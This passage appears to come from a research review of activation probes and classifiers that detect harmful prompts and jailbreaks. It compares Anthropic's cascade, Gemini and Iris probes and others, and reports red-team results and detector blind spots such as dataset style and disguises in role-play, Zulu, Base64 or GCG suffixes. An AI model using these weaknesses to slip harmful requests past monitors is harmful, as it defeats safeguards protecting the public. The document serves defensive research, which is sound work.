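Which layer a probe reads can matter more than how many it reads. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the layer-16 probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.643 for the layer-8 probe. Designers often choose a layer near the middle, which is reasonable but not always best. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested this rule on applications that were not in the probes' training data. The middle layer was best for three of six models, but its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's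 for two others and 0.08 below for the sixth. A probe that reads every layer avoids this choice, which would be a practical advantage even if one well-chosen layer could perform as well.

### From the probe to a deployed system

Anthropic does not rely on the probe alone. In the full system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. For those exchanges, the final score combines the two:

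$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 1.3. The classifier's score can outweigh a moderately suspicious probe score, but only if it is further from zero.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It was a shadow deployment, which usually means the system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on. The probe would have raised far too many alarms if used alone at that setting.

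The probe and the larger classifier work well together because they make somewhat different mistakes. On the red-teamers' exchanges, their rankings agreed less with each other than the rankings of two separate classifiers did. Combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for combining them on the same exchanges they tested, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

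Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the full system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic defines as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They found no attack that worked on all eight questions.

The new system, which added a probe, had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of any system in the study. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none about 48% of the time, so there is little evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to defeat. The saving in computation is much clearer, because the new system needed about an eighth as much.

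None of this tests whether reading more layers improves detection. To test that, Anthropic would have to red-team a version with a one-layer probe in the same way. The larger classifier might correct most of the weaker probe's errors, as long as the probe still passed the exchange on to it.

### One layer, many tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read each prompt's hidden states at a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers did not test an all-layer probe. Using one layer let them store the hidden states on disk and try many designs quickly, while an all-layer probe would need more storage for each additional layer.

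Their main problem was prompt length. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful request in a long document. For example, if each of the request's 50 tokens scores 5 and each of the other 99,950 tokens scores −1, the average is −0.997, almost the same as for a harmless document. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead gives 5.

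Kramár and colleagues tested several ways to combine the tokens. Some of their probes use attention, which here means a weighted average in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token:

| Probe | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
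| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention over all tokens, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

Scoring a prompt by its highest window instead of averaging over the whole prompt reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long prompts from 88% to 3%, without reading another layer. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Relying on a maximum risks false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for one. For example, the linear probe with a running average flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts.

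Even with ten-token windows, the probe that the researchers selected missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the prompt's text, missed 21%.

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe also reads only one layer, the input to block 26 of the company's own model, Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula that allows several layers. The researchers considered the inputs to blocks 23, 26 and 30 but do not report combining them.

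Iris reduces each token's 5,120 numbers to 64 features and feeds them to a small recurrent network. The network updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so its score for the current token can depend on a much earlier request. To train it, the researchers used language models to divide long conversations into more than a million chunks, each with its own label.

This table compares Iris with a small network that scores each token without a running summary, and with Kimi K3, a large language model that reads the text. The researchers chose the thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign traces in a separate validation set:

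| Detector | Harmful chunks detected | Benign chunks flagged | Harmful traces detected | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Network without a running summary | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The running summary seems to help Iris locate the harmful part of a conversation, but it makes little difference to whether the probe catches the conversation at all. Iris flags more harmful chunks partly because it flags more chunks of every kind, though it also did better across a range of low false positive rates. However, the other network read block 30 instead of block 26, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this difference from the effect of memory.

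The labels mattered even more for locating harm. Alfano's group trained pairs of recurrent probes that shared a layer and architecture and differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair had a label for each chunk, and the other had one label per trace. The group scored the probes with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is still chance. In one pair, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests, and the one with trace labels scored 0.64. On whole traces, the probe with trace labels did slightly better, scoring 0.958 against 0.947.

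A one-layer probe can also stop many attacks that it was not designed for. Alfano's group replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made against Beam. Iris would have reduced their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the agent had received no feedback from Iris, so an attacker who could learn from its alarms might succeed considerably more often.

### What the final score measures

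An all-layer probe may use hundreds of thousands of numbers, but it still decides by comparing one score with one threshold. It projects each layer's hidden state onto a direction and adds the results, so two exchanges with very different layer profiles get the same score if their totals are equal. The Gemini probes and Iris can combine features in more complicated ways, but they also compare a score with a threshold. Iris has one threshold for requests and another for the model's replies.

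An all-layer probe differs from a concept score mainly in how researchers find the direction. JBShield's toxic direction comes from comparing 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones, and the researchers choose the layer separately. Training an all-layer probe adjusts the weights at every layer together so that the total separates labelled examples. The resulting direction may not correspond to any concept with a simple name. In the example with layers A and B, B's reading has nothing to do with harm, but the probe gives it a negative weight because this cancels irrelevant variation.

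RTV also applies a single threshold to a single score. Its score rises as a prompt moves away from both groups of ordinary prompts in any direction, whereas a probe's score rises as an exchange moves towards the harmful examples.

In the earlier two-layer example, harmless prompts average 0.20 at both layers and harmful ones average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9 in each group. The best linear probe for separating these groups adds the two readings, so an average harmless prompt scores 0.40 and an average harmful one 1.00. A prompt at (0.10, 0.26) scores 0.36, which makes it look slightly safer than an average harmless prompt. But RTV's rule would flag it, because its Mahalanobis distance from the harmless mean is 7.2. The distance is this large because the two layers' readings almost never differ by that much.

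For a prompt at (0.50, 0.50), the results reverse. The linear probe flags it as harmful, while RTV accepts it because it looks exactly like a plain harmful request. Anthropic's probe is meant to catch harmful exchanges whether or not they contain a jailbreak, so a direction towards harm suits it. RTV leaves plain harmful requests for the model to refuse.

A learned probe could detect the disagreement at (0.10, 0.26) by giving the second layer a positive weight and the first a negative one, if its training data contained enough jailbreaks like it. But a linear probe can learn only one direction of disagreement. With those weights, it would score a prompt at (0.26, 0.10) as especially safe. The Mahalanobis distance is equally large for both prompts, and it doesn't require an example of either.

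That makes labelled data a large part of the comparison. RTV needs as few as 40 calibration prompts, none of them jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 training examples, and Alfano's group trained Iris on more than a million labelled chunks. Anthropic trained its probe on exchanges that a larger classifier had scored for harm. Iris kept improving as its training set grew, with no clear plateau at a million chunks, but the source of the examples also mattered. When Alfano's group trained it only on conversations from their own red-teaming system, it scored 0.70 on deployment and vendor data, compared with 0.84 after training on a similar number of chunks from all these sources. Both scores are on the same scale that stops at a 10% false positive rate.

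## Do these detectors recognise harmful intent or familiar wording?

Iris did worse when its training conversations came from a different source than its test conversations. Other groups have found similar drops with simpler probes and looked for the cause. One likely cause is that the harmful and harmless training prompts differ in style, and a probe can learn that difference instead of the harm.

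### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's final-layer hidden state in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The researchers then trained probes on harmless Alpaca instructions and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets they had not seen. They reported that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, mostly on harmful prompts. The probes still classified 79% to 95% of harmless Dolly prompts correctly, but they detected at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and at most 43% of those in AdvBench.

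One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench prompts. Random guessing would have flagged both at about the same rate, so this probe had learned something misleading. It may have learned to flag questions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. Such a probe would miss nearly all of AdvBench.

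Llorente-Saguer (2026) got much better results in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Directions were fitted in 12 small models using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested on harmful prompts from two other collections. The average AUROC was 0.96 for separating these from Alpaca prompts and about 0.98 for separating them from XSTest's safe prompts. The new harmful prompts were short, direct requests like those in AdvBench, so they probably differed less from the fitting data than the prompts in Wang's tests did. AUROC also doesn't reflect errors caused by a badly placed threshold.

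Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation at the end of every prompt before fitting. All the AdvBench prompts ended with a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did, so checking for final punctuation separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. A detector that reads the last token of the user's text could get a nearly perfect score from the full stop alone.

### Removing the harm and keeping the wording

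A simple text classifier did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which classifies a prompt by counting its words and short phrases. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to tell these datasets apart, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

For a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless words while keeping the grammar the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned ones as harmful, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

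This is good evidence that sentence form triggered many of the false alarms. It would be stronger if the researchers had also had GPT-4o reword the original harmful prompts while keeping them harmful, to test whether its style alone could prevent an alarm. The cleaned prompts may also have been odd, because the researchers told GPT-4o to choose words that resembled the originals, such as "book" for "bomb".

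Changing the layer didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca detected 23% of AdvBench prompts at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32% at the middle layer and 42% at the last. Yet three of the models, when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, were at least 96% accurate on four standard datasets. The models could evidently recognise harm that the probes missed. Those four datasets did not include the cleaned prompts, so it is unclear how the models would have judged "How to make a bread".

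### Leaving out a whole dataset

The usual way to test a probe, cross-validation, splits the prompts at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead left out one dataset at a time, trained a classifier on all the others and tested it on the missing one. The collection contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary text. AUROC fell in all four models:

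| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The results for individual datasets varied much more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench, and flagged 17% of ordinary emails from the company Enron. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, but the same method on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

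Cross-validation is too easy partly because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A detector can classify these prompts correctly just by recognising their dataset. This is easy, as another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its hidden state 89% of the time.

Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. Fourteen of the 50 most influential features in one version of the Llama classifier depended heavily on particular datasets, but removing those 14 changed AUROC by only 0.001. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 percentage points. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, so information about the dataset seems to overlap with information about harm. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

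Part of the drop may also have causes other than reliance on familiar wording. A dataset left out of training may contain a kind of attack that none of the others has, so the classifier is tested on new content as well as new wording. The overall AUROC may also be lower because it pools scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ.

Even after the drop, the probe detected jailbreaks better than text classifiers did. With a stricter threshold, it caught 60% of jailbreaks from unfamiliar datasets with a false positive rate of 3.7%, while Llama Guard caught 29% with a rate of 3.0%. Llama Guard was better on plain harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 65%.

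### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If a model can recognise harm when asked, a probe might do better by reading the hidden states after the model has been asked whether the prompt is harmful. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to start its reply by labelling the input malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and generates its reply from the original prompt, reusing the computation already done for that prompt.

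The researchers tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B with 13 public datasets, nine of which contained attacks. As in Fomin's earlier study, they left each dataset out of training before testing on it. The title promises results "in the wild", but the tests did not use live traffic. To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they compared it with one that merely asked the model to read carefully and another that asked for a label of A or B without saying what the letters meant. These are the average changes in percentage points, compared with adding nothing:

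| Added instruction | AUROC: Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Detection at 1% false positives: Llama, Qwen, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4, +0.8, +0.6 | −9.1, +4.7, +17.3 |
| Label the input A or B | +3.6, +1.2, +2.7 | −8.4, +4.2, +17.6 |
| Label it malicious or benign | +3.8, +0.6, +3.2 | +19.6, +4.5, +24.2 |

Meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as meaningful ones, so most of that gain came from asking for a classification, whatever the categories were. Naming the categories mattered more at the strict threshold a service would need. On Llama, it raised the average detection rate at that threshold from 31% to 51%, which is useful but still leaves about half of the attacks undetected. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe recognises harm itself.

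### Training with very few attacks

Another way to deal with an unfamiliar attack is to retrain the probe as soon as the first examples appear. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to do this with one to ten positive examples. They found that training on all the available negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 in a test with 1,750 legitimate emails and 0.055 in a test with 340 honest answers.

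None of these tests involved jailbreaks, and the conditions were favourable. The probes detected spam and dishonest answers, each probe read one layer, and the researchers kept only examples that the model itself could classify correctly. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the benefit mostly disappeared. AUROC rose by 0.012, but detection at 1% false positives fell by 3 points. A service can easily add ordinary prompts because it has plenty of them. But if the first ten examples of a new jailbreak all use the same template, nothing in the training data would make the probe detect the harm rather than the template.

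### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flagged requests for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues included a keyword test in their study of their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). MTK reads the last token's hidden state at every layer. At each layer, it ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts together by their distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and 15.5 if ten harmful prompts come first and ten harmless ones follow. The averages from all the layers form the prompt's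 layer profile. MTK flags the prompt if an outlier detector trained on harmless prompts' profiles classifies its profile as an outlier.

The researchers set each detector's threshold to give about 5% false positives on Dolly, then tested it on harmless OR-Bench prompts that contain alarming words. MTK flagged 2% of these while catching 95% of GCG jailbreaks. HiddenDetect, which adds up scores over several layers, flagged 6% and caught 83%. HSF, a classifier that reads only the final layer, flagged 32% and caught 38%.

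MTK's harmless reference prompts included 200 from OR-Bench, which may be why it flagged fewer OR-Bench prompts than ordinary ones. Adding OR-Bench examples to the other detectors' training data reduced their false alarms, but also tended to make them catch fewer jailbreaks. A detector doesn't need to read several layers to have a low false positive rate on harmless prompts with alarming words. Another detector, SaP, reads one layer and flagged only 3% of the OR-Bench prompts without OR-Bench examples in its training data, though it caught just 73% of the jailbreaks.

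GCG prompts end in a strange suffix and OR-Bench prompts don't, so a detector could also pass the keyword test by detecting only the suffix, regardless of what the prompts request.

### Style inside a concept direction

JBShield and RTV both build their directions from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so both can pick up differences in style. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for harm and one for style. Harmless calibration prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (3, 4), so the two sets differ more in style than in harm. The normalised difference-of-means direction is then (0.6, 0.8).

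A harmless request written in the style of the harmful dataset is at (0, 4), with a projection of 3.2. A harmful request written in the style of the harmless dataset is at (3, 0), with a projection of 1.8. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request also flags the harmless one.

Reading three layers instead of one doesn't fix this if the direction at each layer comes from the same two datasets. The harmless request could score 3.2 at all three layers, and that agreement would make the mistake look more convincing. A learned probe can sometimes subtract an irrelevant signal by comparing layers, but it needs training examples in which style and harm vary separately. If the two always occur together, the labels fit both equally well.

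However, the two designs would make different mistakes. A toxic score tends to flag harmless prompts that share the style of the harmful dataset. Derya and Sunar's detector might accept those prompts, because it accepts anything that resembles either group, but it could flag harmless prompts in a style that neither group contains. Using the Mahalanobis distance doesn't prevent errors on unfamiliar data either. In Fomin's tests with whole datasets left out, a simple detector based on that distance was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the trained classifier.

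### Matched prompts

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested how well a direction built from AdvBench and Alpaca distinguishes harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. Language models wrote 450 pairs of such requests with similar phrasing, and Schwarz checked every pair by hand. For example, the harmful request in a pair might ask for help deploying malware and the harmless one for help analysing it.

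The direction's AUROC was at least 0.996 in all five models on ordinary test prompts, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. With thresholds carried over from the original datasets, the detector caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. It flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts at the same thresholds, so a detector can pass a keyword test and still fail this one.

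The direction did contain some information about harm. In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. Suppose the harmful malware request scores 9 and its harmless partner 7, while a harmful request about locks scores 6 and its harmless partner 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but a threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one about malware.

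Hidden states also did better than words alone. Two text classifiers trained on the same original data had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57 on the matched pairs. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on hidden states from some of the pairs and tested them on the others, AUROC was at least 0.98. The hidden states therefore contained the information needed to separate the pairs, but the original direction had not captured it. However, a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.955 after the same kind of training, so the matched pairs still contained verbal clues.

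In Schwarz's experiments, two single-layer measures did better on the 70 pairs than a measure based on differences between layers. The single-layer measures, which corrected for how the layer's coordinates vary together, had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 for the multi-layer measure. With thresholds set in advance, the single-layer measures caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. Schwarz fitted all three measures to a larger and more varied collection than AdvBench and Alpaca, so the correction may not explain all of the improvement over the original direction.

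These were plain English requests without jailbreaks, and the matching was imperfect. An automated judge found that 93% of all pairs shared a topic, but only 72% had a similar form of request.

### A test for disguised harm

A test for jailbreak detectors could pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one and disguise both in the same way. For example, "Explain how to open a neighbour's lock without being noticed" and "Explain how to fit a neighbour's lock without scratching the door" would both appear in plain English, inside the same role-play template, in Zulu and in Base64. The test would also append a GCG suffix optimised for the harmful request to both requests. The detector's calibration set should contain none of the test topics or templates.

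JBShield and RTV are meant to flag only the harmful request in disguise. The pattern of alarms would show what a detector responds to:

| What the detector responds to | Harmless, plain | Harmful, plain | Harmless, disguised | Harmful, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| The disguise | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Harm in any form | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |

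With $f$ for the share of prompts flagged in each column, one number summarises the pattern:

$$D = (f_{\text{harmful, disguised}} - f_{\text{harmless, disguised}}) - (f_{\text{harmful, plain}} - f_{\text{harmless, plain}})$$

$D$ is 1 for a detector that responds only to disguised harm, and 0 for one that responds only to the disguise or only to harm. A detector that flags 95% of harmful and 80% of harmless requests in a template, and 5% of each when plain, has a $D$ of 0.15. JBShield's results on refilled AutoDAN templates suggest a similarly low $D$ on two models. For a detector meant to catch all harmful requests, only the first bracket matters.

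Results should be reported separately for each disguise, because a detector could handle role-play well and still flag everything in Zulu. Whether RTV does this is unresolved. The test should also check that the model understands the disguised request, for instance by asking it to translate the Zulu back into English, and record whether it gives a harmful answer. A model that cannot decode a Base64 prompt cannot represent its harmful meaning, and the prompt poses little danger. If about 300 harmless prompts in a given disguise triggered no alarms, the false positive rate for that disguise would probably be below 1%.

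Running RTV on these prompts with one layer and with three, at the same false positive rate on plain prompts, would show whether the extra layers help it detect disguised harm. Both versions should also be run with directions computed from matched pairs. When the prompts in a pair share a style, subtracting one from the other removes most of that style, so this comparison would show how much of any remaining error comes from the calibration data.
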